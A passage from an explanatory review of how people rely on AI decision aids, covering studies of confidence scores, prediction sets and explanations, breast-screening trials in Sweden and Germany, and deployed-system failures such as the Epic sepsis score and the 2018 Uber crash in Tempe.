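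Studies summarise such counts differently. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports how often people switch to the AI's answer when they disagree with it (65% here) and how often their final answer matches the AI's (93% here). The paper considers switching the stricter measure of trust, because the match rate includes all the cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start.

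*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) defines overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong outputs that a person accepts. By that definition the doctor's overreliance is 70%, because her final answer matches 7 of the classifier's 10 wrong outputs. But she had made four of those mistakes before she saw the classifier's outputs, so those four aren't evidence that it misled her.

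### Poor reliance or poor information?

The doctor seems to rely on the classifier too little, because she would have got 90 scans right by always following it, one more than she did, but also too much, because she accepted most of its errors. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out that the usual definition of appropriate reliance leads to this kind of contradiction. They propose comparing the person with an ideal decision maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly.

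Suppose the metric marks 12 of the 20 disagreements as high confidence, and the classifier is right on 11 of them. It marks the other 8 as low confidence, and the classifier is right on 3. The comparison then needs four numbers:

1. The baseline is the better of the two working alone, which is the classifier with 90 right.
2. The benchmark is the ideal decision maker, who follows the classifier on the 12 high-confidence disagreements and the doctor on the other 8. That gives 76 + 11 + 5 = 92 right.
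3. An ideal decision maker who had to switch as often as the doctor did, 13 times, would get 91.75 right on average.
4. The doctor got 89 right.

reliance loss = 92 − 91.75 = 0.25 scans

discrimination loss = 91.75 − 89 = 2.75 scans

The reliance loss comes from switching too often or too rarely, and the discrimination loss comes from switching on the wrong scans. Guo and colleagues divide both by the gap between benchmark and baseline to compare experiments. Telling this doctor to trust the classifier less would gain her at most a quarter of a scan, so she needs help telling good outputs from bad ones.

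Guo and colleagues applied this method to three published experiments. In one, people answered logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT) with help from an AI. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from misjudging which questions to follow it on.

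In another of the experiments, people tried to recognise fake hotel reviews. According to Zhang and colleagues, they were right 51% of the time and the AI was right 87% of the time. Even an ideal combination of the two would barely have improved on the AI alone, so the experiment could hardly have shown people and AI complementing each other. In such a task, anything that makes people trust the AI more raises their accuracy, even if they can't tell its errors from its correct answers.

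The benchmark is hard to estimate when no two cases are alike, because an ideal decision maker fitted to the results can learn the answer to each case. Guo and colleagues' main estimates are therefore upper bounds and may exaggerate the discrimination loss. A more cautious calculation led to the same conclusions.

### Why a higher trust rating is not a better decision

Many studies ask people how much they trust the system. In *Toward a Human-Centered Metric for Evaluating Trust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Esposito, Desolda and Lanzilotti (2025) list three common questionnaires: the Trust in Automated System Test, the Multidimensional Measure of Trust, and Trust in Automation. They warn that the answers may not match what people do, partly because people tend to judge an experience by its most intense moment and its end.

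Their alternative measures how far the AI's output shifts a person's decisions. In a made-up example, doctors diagnose pneumonia in 4 of 10 X-rays before seeing the output and in 9 of 10 afterwards, for a score of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. This avoids the problems of self-reports, but the score would be the same if all five new diagnoses were wrong. It could also miss changes entirely, since adding three diagnoses of pneumonia and withdrawing three others would give a score of zero.

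A study of spinal tuberculosis shows that a trust rating can reveal very little. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to outline infected areas on MRI scans. They computed its uncertainty by running it many times with random parts switched off, which requires access to its internals. Nine physicians each reviewed the outlines for 30 patients. For half the patients, they also saw a map with the uncertain areas coloured.

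| Average | Outline only | Outline and map |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the outline (1–5) | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Quality of the outline (1–5) | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Review time | 45.2 seconds | 38.6 seconds |

The researchers had chosen ten patients with good outlines, ten with middling ones and ten with poor ones. A useful map should raise trust in the good outlines and lower it in the poor ones, but the study reports only the overall average. The map marked the faulty area in four of five obvious failures. The study doesn't report whether the physicians noticed those failures more often with the map, or whether they would have made better decisions about surgery.

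The other results are also ambiguous. The physicians rated the outlines as better when they saw the map, although the map doesn't change the outline. They also worked faster, perhaps because the map directed them to the doubtful areas or because it reassured them and they checked less. Trust rose by 0.9 points among trainees and by 0.4 among the most senior physicians, but each group had only three people, so the gap could reflect individual differences.

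A lower trust rating can also be misleading. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), participants' average rating of their trust in an underconfident AI's accuracy was 4.99 in one experiment and 4.42 in a second, which gave participants support in calibrating their trust. An underconfident AI is right more often than its confidence scores suggest, so there was no obvious reason to trust its accuracy less. Ratings of a well-calibrated AI hardly differed between the experiments (5.17 and 5.01).

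### Confidence scores change reliance more than accuracy

Zhang and colleagues asked 72 online workers to guess whether people in a 1994 census earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, and earned a few cents for each correct answer. After 20 practice cases, they did 40 more. For each, they gave their own answer, then chose between it and the AI's. Half the workers also saw a confidence score with each case, in the form "correct 8 times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one".

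As intended, workers who saw the AI's confidence score switched to its answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, while workers who didn't see the score switched about equally often at every confidence level. The score had this effect even when workers had to decide whether to delegate a case without seeing the AI's answer. But workers who saw the score were no more accurate in their final answers than those who didn't. Without help, the workers were right 65% of the time and the AI was right 75% of the time.

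Zhang and colleagues explain that the same cases were difficult for the workers and the AI. When the AI's confidence was high, the workers usually agreed with it already, so they had little to gain from switching to its answer. When its confidence was low, the workers were even less accurate than the AI. The hospital could have the same problem. If the classifier is right on 60% of low-confidence scans and a doctor on 55%, a warning that leads her to use her own judgement instead will result in more errors.

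The researchers tried to give some workers an advantage by withholding a person's marital status from the AI and telling the workers they had done this. It made no clear difference to how often the workers switched. Marital status was the most important single fact for the prediction, but withholding it reduced the AI's accuracy by only about one percentage point, so the advantage was small. A doctor who has examined the patient may have much more information that the classifier lacks.

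### Does accuracy on similar cases work better?

In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) argue that doctors should see how well an AI did on past cases like the current one. They cite an experiment with 272 participants that compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance. They report that giving the AI's accuracy on similar cases improved decisions, but giving its overall accuracy did not.

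*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) appears to have described the same experiment a year earlier. The participants were American adults recruited online, with an average age of 37. They guessed whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year, which required no medical knowledge. The AI was right in 80% of cases. The researchers then trained a decision tree on its errors, much like the tree in an uncertainty wrapper, and used the AI's accuracy within each leaf as its accuracy for "similar individuals". Unlike a wrapper, the tree gave no upper bound on the error rate.

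Each participant did 10 practice cases and then 40 that counted towards a bonus of up to $4. These were the average shares of correct answers:

| What participants saw | Correct |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer and its overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| The answer and its accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |
| The answer and its confidence score | 82.5% |

People who saw a plain confidence score did at least as well as people who saw the AI's accuracy on similar cases, and both groups were significantly more accurate than people without an AI. But the group that saw accuracy on similar cases was only 2.5 percentage points more accurate than people who saw only the AI's answer. With about 55 people in each group and scores that varied this much, a gap of that size could easily be chance.

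The experiment also couldn't test which metric detects errors better, because the researchers chose cases where both numbers were above 80% or both were below it. Participants in the two groups therefore received much the same warnings, and mainly the wording differed. A doctor may still find the similar-case figure easier to question, because she can ask what makes the cases similar.

#### When the metric is wrong too

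The AI was wrong on 8 of the 40 cases. On four of these the metrics were low, which was a useful warning, and on the other four they were misleadingly high. The table compares the odds of following the AI's wrong answer with the odds among people who saw only the answer:

| What participants saw | Metric low | Metric high |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 0.61 times the odds | 2.8 times the odds |
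| Accuracy on similar cases | 0.55 times the odds | 1.9 times the odds |

Both metrics therefore helped people catch some errors and made them accept others. In the 2025 results, when the AI was wrong but confident, people who saw the similar-case figure were more likely to follow the AI than people who saw no metric. They followed it less often than people who saw the confidence score, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Gurney and colleagues nonetheless describe the similar-case figure as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident.

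How much a trust metric helps must depend on how often it is high for wrong outputs, which tests on stored data can measure. The researchers set the metric to be high for half of all errors. A metric that more reliably ranked correct outputs above wrong ones would probably have raised people's accuracy more.

The result may not carry over to doctors. Participants learned the right answer after every case, so they could discover when the metric was misleading, but radiologists rarely get such prompt feedback. Participants also made better decisions without reporting that they understood the AI better, so Gurney and colleagues suggest that people learn to calibrate their trust through exposure rather than explanation. The experiment can't establish this because every group had the same amount of practice. Their advice for clinical systems is reasonable, but it needs to be tested with clinicians.

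### Prediction sets in a preregistered trial

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether prediction sets help people choose a single answer. They preregistered the trial, which means that they published their plan before collecting data, so they couldn't choose their main comparisons after seeing the results. The 450 participants in the main experiment came from an online platform and did one of three tasks:

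- recognise an object in a photograph taken from an awkward angle and shown for 0.22 seconds (20 classes)
- identify the emotion in an online comment (10 classes)
- identify what kind of thing a name in a sentence refers to (10 classes)

For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most probable classes, and 50 saw a conformal prediction set. The sets and the lists of three contained the true class about equally often. The sets were smaller, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 classes, and their size showed how uncertain the model was.

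Each result is an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by how much accuracy typically varies between people. With an effect size of 0.5, a random person from the better group would be more accurate than a random person from the other group about 64% of the time.

| Task | Sets vs no help | List of three vs no help | Sets vs list of three |
|---|---|---|---|
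| Objects | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Names | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the 0.3 difference. On the emotion task, people were right 59.1% of the time with sets and 55.4% with lists of three. The sets didn't make people consistently faster.

The sets helped most when they contained only one class. In those cases, people shown a list of three still had to consider two extra classes that the model had almost ruled out. Accuracy on the emotion task fell to 56.9% when the researchers used a method that produced larger sets. No group in the trial saw a single label with a confidence score, so the trial doesn't show that a set is better than this simpler metric.

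The results of a second trial partly conflict with those of the first. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), 600 people labelled images with prediction sets, with lists of the most probable classes, or without help. People were less accurate with sets than with lists on images like those in the training data, but more accurate with sets of any size on unfamiliar images.

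The trials used different images and different lists, so it is hard to tell why their results disagree. In the first trial, neither the sets nor the lists included probabilities or ranked the classes, so the lists gave less information than they could have. The advantage on unfamiliar images is encouraging, although the usual coverage guarantee doesn't apply to them.

### What explanations do to decisions

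Explanations can make people more certain without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to find the missing panel in visual pattern puzzles. Participants answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation, which was either text written by a language model or a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI.

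| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Own confidence (1–5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The gain in accuracy came entirely from seeing the AI's answer, while confidence rose only after people saw the explanation. In a follow-up with 100 people, the AI was right on six puzzles out of ten. People who saw a written explanation corrected 16.2% of its errors. Those who saw the probability of each possible answer corrected 37.5%, although with 20 people per group, this difference could be due to chance.

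Written explanations had the opposite effect on logic questions from the LSAT. The AI was again right on six questions out of ten, and 80 people saw one of four kinds of help:

| Help | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
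| With a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Always accepting the AI's answer would have given 60% accuracy, so only the last group did better. This is probably because a reader can check a written argument about a logic question step by step, while a description of a visual pattern is harder to check. The researchers didn't test this. If it is right, an explanation of a brain scan may work more like one for a visual puzzle, since highlighting a region doesn't show the doctor why it isn't a bleed.

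Other evidence on explanations is mixed. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* reports the benefit named in its title. In a second experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a bar chart showed how each fact had contributed to the AI's guess about a person's income. The chart didn't help people recognise doubtful guesses, but only nine people saw it, too few to rule out a useful effect.

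#### Teaching people that explanations can fail

One possible remedy is to train people to criticise the AI. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with 234 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI highlighted the words that had influenced its answer. Before the main task, some participants practised on eight reviews, looking for errors in the AI's answers and highlights and receiving immediate feedback.

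The training made people rely on the AI less, but not more appropriately. The researchers suspect that people who saw its weaknesses early came to underestimate it. The examples may have contributed, because the AI was wrong on four of the eight practice reviews. A hospital that trained its doctors only on the classifier's most instructive mistakes might lead them to greatly overestimate how often it is wrong.

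### Trainees reading mammograms

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru et al., 2026) studied ten radiology trainees with 3 to 12 months' experience of breast imaging. The trainees read 112 examinations and rated each breast on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Four weeks later they saw the same images again, with their first ratings and a commercial AI's output. The AI marked suspicious areas and gave a suspicion level of none, low, medium or high, which measures predicted risk and is not a trust metric.

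The trainees changed their BI-RADS rating in 9.7% of 2,230 readings and changed only their confidence in another 14.6%. Of the breasts that two experts rated as suspicious (category 4 or 5), the share that trainees also rated that way rose from 72.0% to 82.3%, with no clear increase in false alarms.

This result is promising, but a second look or a month of extra training could have produced some of the improvement. Every trainee read the images first without the AI and then with it, and no group read them twice without it. The study also used the experts' opinion as its reference rather than biopsy results, so it doesn't show that the trainees found more cancers.

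### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

The usual argument for keeping a doctor in charge is that she and the classifier will do better together than either would alone. Guo and colleagues cite many studies in which people with an AI did worse than the AI by itself. Several of the experiments described here allow the comparison:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
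|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes (Behzad and colleagues) | 78.0% | 80% | 79.0–82.5% |
| Visual puzzles (Cohen and colleagues) | 24.6% | 60% | 53.5–60.5% |
| Logic questions (Cohen and colleagues) | Not tested | 60% | 47.0–72.5% |
| Emotions (Cresswell and colleagues) | Below 55.4% | 67.2% | 55.4–59.1% |
| Objects (Cresswell and colleagues) | Above 83.3% | 83.3% | Higher still with sets |

The clearest success was on the object task, where people were already better than the model. On the emotion task, the model was better, and people using its help did worse than the model alone. This fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation that to improve on a stronger AI, people have to recognise its errors and also know the right answer in those cases.

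In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), a study of skin cancer images, participants were right on 53% of cases before they saw the AI's prediction, far below the AI's own accuracy. Seeing the prediction raised their accuracy on every case where the AI was right and lowered it on every case where it was wrong. Overall, they were no more accurate than the AI.

Using the metric to choose who decides, as a monitor that rejects doubtful outputs does, might work better than asking the person to weigh it each time. Cohen and colleagues calculated what would have happened in their puzzle experiment if a program had accepted the AI's answer whenever the gap between its two highest probabilities was large enough, and otherwise used the person's answer. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% when the same people decided every case. They made this calculation after the experiment,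 so it needs a new test.

### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from whether people have information that the AI lacks. The mammography trainees had three-dimensional images that the AI couldn't analyse, which gave them a basis for overruling it. The people guessing incomes had nearly the same facts as the AI, so they had little chance of correcting it even when a metric showed them where to look.

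Experts are better able to take over when the metric is low, but they may also discount good advice. Cohen and colleagues found that people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's. In the tuberculosis study, the map raised trust least among the most senior physicians. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) notes that the adviser's reputation and style also affect whether people take advice, and that people may discount even high-quality advice.

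The AI's accuracy also matters, but most experiments hold it constant. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues, in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and HHAI Performance*, describe a design that varies it. They use three image classifiers, including one far less accurate than people and one about as accurate, and either hide each classifier's confidence or show it as darker or lighter colours. This design can separate the effect of displaying confidence from the effect of the AI's accuracy.

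Time pressure and stakes are harder to reproduce in an experiment. The pilots had to act while the simulated aircraft was flying. Zhang and colleagues made their workers wait ten seconds before submitting an answer, to encourage careful thought, and a mistake cost them two cents. A doctor with a long queue of scans might look only at the metric or ignore it, and these experiments can't show which.

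The AI also made far more errors in these experiments than most operators would see. It was wrong on 20% of the incomes in the experiment by Behzad and colleagues and on 40% of the puzzles and logic questions. If the hospital's metric left a 2.4% error rate among accepted outputs, a doctor who read 40 scans with accepted outputs each day would see about one error a day. None of these experiments tested whether people keep checking when errors are that rare.

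## Clinical trials, deployed systems and accidents

In breast screening, unlike in most of the experiments, radiologists read images from real patients, and only about five or six women in 1,000 turn out to have cancer. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is a lot of work to find few cancers. Several programmes have therefore tried using an AI score to decide how much attention each examination gets.

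### A randomised trial in Sweden

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a trial in southwest Sweden that Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to a procedure built around a commercial AI. The AI gave each examination a score from 1 to 10, which determined what happened next:

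| Score | Procedure |
|---|---|
| 1–9 | One radiologist reads the images |
| 10 | Two radiologists read them |
| Top 1% of scores | Two radiologists read them and recall the woman for more tests unless the finding is an obvious false alarm |

The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists were supposed to look at only after reading the images on their own.

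The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported screening would miss more cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) answers this by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round (or within two years).

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
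|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI procedure found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The interval cancer rate was 0.88 times the rate with standard screening, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This meets the trial's goal of ruling out an increase of 20% or more, but it doesn't establish that the AI reduced interval cancers.

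The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers followed. Some of the other extra cancers might have been found at the next screening round, and some might never have caused harm. The types of cancer found make the second possibility less worrying: 53 of the 76 were invasive, and none of the rest were low-grade.

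Because the trial was randomised, it is good evidence that the whole procedure works, at least in a Swedish programme with one brand of AI and one brand of mammography machine. The trial can't separate the effect of the routing from that of the marks or the visible scores. The researchers showed the scores partly to bias the radiologists, so that they would be more alert with high-risk images and less inclined to raise false alarms with low-risk ones.

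The number of recalls also depended on the radiologists' judgement. They recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women with the highest AI scores. Recalling all of them automatically would have added about 400 recalls to the 1,110 that took place. In the 0.7% of examinations where the AI produced no score, the woman got standard double reading.

### An observational study in Germany

PRAIM was much larger but had a weaker design. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read every examination. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist had chosen to use the AI software.

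The software computed a suspicion score between 0 and 1 and applied two thresholds. It tagged the least suspicious examinations, about 60% of them, as "normal". For the most suspicious 1.5%, it prepared a "safety net". If a radiologist read one of these and found nothing, the software showed an alert that marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The alert appeared only after the radiologist had decided, to limit automation bias. The software gave no advice on the remaining examinations.

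The safety-net alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the other radiologist might have caught some of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct.

After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 per 1,000 screened without it, an increase of 17.6%. The recall rate hardly differed, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

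The adjustment matters because some radiologists preferred to use the AI software for examinations it had already tagged as normal and their usual software for the others. This left more cancers in the comparison group. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without, a gain of only about 8%, and radiologists recalled more women with AI (44.5 against 38.4). The researchers tested their method on a fake intervention, and it correctly found almost no effect. Still, more than half of the reported gain depends on the adjustment, and MASAI did not need one.

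PRAIM also can't show how much reading the AI saves, because two radiologists still read every examination. They spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. The researchers simulated a programme in which nobody reads the "normal" examinations to estimate what automation might do. In the simulation, reading fell by 56.7%, recalls fell by 15%, and detection was still 16.7% higher than without AI.

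Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 "normal" examinations in the AI group, and the simulated programme would have missed all of them. Both the AI and the radiologists may have missed others. Counting those takes two to three years of follow-up, and the 2025 paper has no results on interval cancers.

### Risk scores are not reliability scores

The scores in both studies are predicted risks based on how suspicious an image looks, not trust metrics. In MASAI, screening found cancer in at most 338 (9%) of the 3,800 women with a score of 10, so a 10 does not mean that cancer is certain.

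A risk score near 0 or 1 implies a high confidence score, so the German software gives no result for scores in the middle of the range. But a low risk score can also come from an image the software handles badly, such as one from an unfamiliar machine, and neither study had a separate check for that.

#### A simulation of letting the AI decide when it is certain

*AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (Radiological Society of North America, 2025) describes a model from Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands that outputs a probability of cancer and a separate estimate of how uncertain that probability is. If the uncertainty is low, the AI alone decides whether to recall the woman; otherwise, two radiologists read the images as usual.

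This was a simulation on 41,469 stored examinations from 2003 to 2018. The researchers used half of them to choose the thresholds and the other half to test them. The AI's classifications counted as certain for 38% of the examinations, so radiologists would have read only the remaining 62%. The recall rate would have been 23.6 per 1,000 instead of 23.9, and the detection rate 6.6 per 1,000 instead of 6.7.

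The uncertainty estimate separated easier cases from harder ones. The AI's AUROC for detecting cancer was 0.96 on cases rated certain and 0.87 on cases rated uncertain. The best uncertainty measure was the entropy of the average cancer probability for the most suspicious region. With only two outcomes, this entropy is closely related to the plain confidence score.

The AI could still be wrong when it was certain. It was certain that one 52-year-old woman didn't need a recall, but she had an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. The first radiologist also missed the cancer, but the second found it.

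A simulation can't show how radiologists would behave if they read only the uncertain examinations. It also can't always show whether the AI would have been right to recall a woman whom the radiologists had sent home, because she had no further tests at the time. The AI alone would have made about 19% of the recall decisions, but Verboom notes that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. She recommends a prospective trial.

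#### Three zones for the radiologist

*Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram Interpretation?* (Hall, 2026) describes a system presented at the RSNA meeting that ended on 3 December 2026. The system leaves the decision with the radiologist and sorts the AI's outputs into three zones: reliable positives, reliable negatives, and uncertain cases in which radiologists should use their own judgement.

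Average sensitivity, the share of cancers detected, was 95% with this system, compared with 73.3% with a standard AI and 61.7% without help. The share of negative readings that were correct was 94.6%, compared with 71.1% with the standard AI and 66.4% without help. False alarms and overall AUROC did not differ significantly from those of unaided reading.

These figures come from a test on selected cases and are not a prediction of what would happen in a screening programme. If a third of the negative readings were wrong without help, roughly half of the women in the test must have had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in Swedish screening. Radiologists who see a cancer in every second case probably read differently from those who see one or two a week. The improvement in sensitivity is large enough to justify a bigger study, which Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, also calls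 for.

### A threshold that failed within two weeks

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) first tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 stored examinations from Britain's National Health Service. In a simulation using these examinations, replacing the second reader with the AI cut reading time by 32% and raised cancer detection by 17.7%.

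They then ran the AI silently at 12 London sites, where it processed 9,266 new examinations without affecting anyone's care. They had set its thresholds using scans from around 2016. After about two weeks, they compared the share of women the AI would have recalled with the share recalled by the first human reader, and lowered the AI's sensitivity:

| Share of women flagged for recall | Service 1 | Service 2 |
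|---|---|---|
| AI, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, new threshold | 6.7% | 10% |
| First reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The AI ranked cases as well as before, with a per-breast AUROC of 0.98 on both the stored and the new examinations. The threshold failed, which is the pattern that tests on shifted data had suggested. At the second service, even the new threshold missed the researchers' target, which was for the AI to flag at most two percentage points more women than the first reader did.

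Kelly and colleagues suggest several causes. The sites had newer machines, and one newer model had a recall rate of 10.9% in the stored data, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor. Human readers had also become less likely to recall healthy women, and the mix of patients had changed.

The recall rate is practical to monitor because it is available immediately, while the true diagnoses can take years. MASAI's figures allow a similar check. The software was set up to give a score of 10 to about 10% of examinations but gave it to only 7.2%, so about 1,500 fewer women had a second reader than the design implied.

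But a recall rate measures how many women the AI flags, not whether they have cancer, so it could stay the same if the AI began to miss one kind of cancer and raised a few more false alarms. Checking accuracy directly takes much longer. The London sites found 73 cancers in about two months, and Kelly and colleagues estimate that a reliable comparison needs 150 to 200 cancers in each group of women.

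### What rejected images cost in Thailand

Google had a different problem a few years earlier with an AI that screens for diabetic eye disease. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. The nurses photographed patients' eyes and, before the AI, sent the pictures to a specialist, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. The AI was meant to give a result in under ten minutes with more than 90% accuracy, according to an article excerpted in Slashdot's *Google's Medical AI Was Super Accurate in a Lab*.

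In its first months, the system rejected about a fifth of photographs because they were too dark or blurred. Poor photographs were common because many clinics had no room that the nurses could darken. Rejecting them is sensible, since a patient wrongly told she has no disease could lose her sight, but patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, which could mean a long journey and lost wages. Nurses had to retake photographs and explain referrals that they sometimes thought were unnecessary.

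Both the quality threshold and the clinics' working conditions caused the problem, and a laboratory accuracy figure that excludes rejected images would not have revealed it. Observations and interviews are a good way to discover such problems, but they can't show whether patients' diagnoses got better or worse.

In a later study in the Thai national programme, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*, retina specialists checked every image as a safeguard. Of 7,651 patients, 31.5% needed a referral because of disease, ungradable photographs or poor eyesight. A clinic that plans only for patients with disease will therefore have too few appointments.

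### A sepsis score that ranked patients poorly

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software, sold a score meant to warn of it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, a 2021 University of Michigan study, compared the score with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays. The score's AUROC for predicting sepsis was 0.63, while Epic's documents had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

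At the alert threshold the hospital used, the score flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so a staff member who responded to every alert would have checked about eight patients for each real case.

The London hospitals could largely correct their problem by moving a threshold, but the sepsis score's main problem was that it separated patients with and without sepsis poorly. Its AUROC was 0.63, so a lower threshold would catch more cases only by adding many more false alarms. The study looked back at one hospital system's records, so it doesn't show how the score performed elsewhere or how much harm the missed cases caused. Its results are still a good reason for buyers to test a vendor's score on local patients before using it.

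### The fatal crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed what the software had computed in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its label for her:

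| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
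| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road.

By 2.6 seconds before the impact, the label had changed at least five times, which was evidence that the classifier didn't recognise what was in front of it. The uncertainty wrapper that Groß and colleagues later built for traffic-sign recognition uses this kind of information. Uber's software did not slow the car or alert the operator in response to the changes.

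A warning at that point could have been early enough for the car to stop. The car was doing about 45 mph and was roughly 50 metres away. The software limited braking to 7 m/s², increasing by at most 5 m/s² each second, so the car would have needed about 42 metres to stop. A half-second delay would have used up the margin, but even late braking would have reduced the speed of the collision. Such a rule would need testing on ordinary drives, because labels may also change repeatedly for harmless objects.

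Uber's engineers worried about this kind of false alarm. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. The first audible warning came 0.2 seconds before impact. By then the software could no longer avoid the collision, and in that case it was designed only to slow the car gradually.

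The operator was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show, until about a second before the crash. The investigators named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They also blamed Uber's safety culture. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars, rarely checked whether the remaining one was paying attention, and disabled Volvo's built-in collision warning and emergency braking while its own system was driving.

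The procedure around the classifier determined the outcome, although better use of the unstable labels might have prevented the crash. An investigation of one crash can establish this sequence of events in detail, but not how often the labels were unstable or operators looked away on other drives.

Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's movement history when the object's label changes, and so that it brakes hard even if it can only reduce the force of a collision. It also restored the second operator and Volvo's safety systems. Fortune (2019) reported that the company told investigators the new software would have recognised the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

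## What operators say they need and what the rules require

In the deployed systems, developers and managers mostly decided what operators would see. Researchers have also asked operators what makes them trust an AI, and regulators have started to specify what developers must tell operators. Operators tend to ask about the individual patient, while most rules require figures about the whole system.

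### Why stated accuracy hardly raised trust

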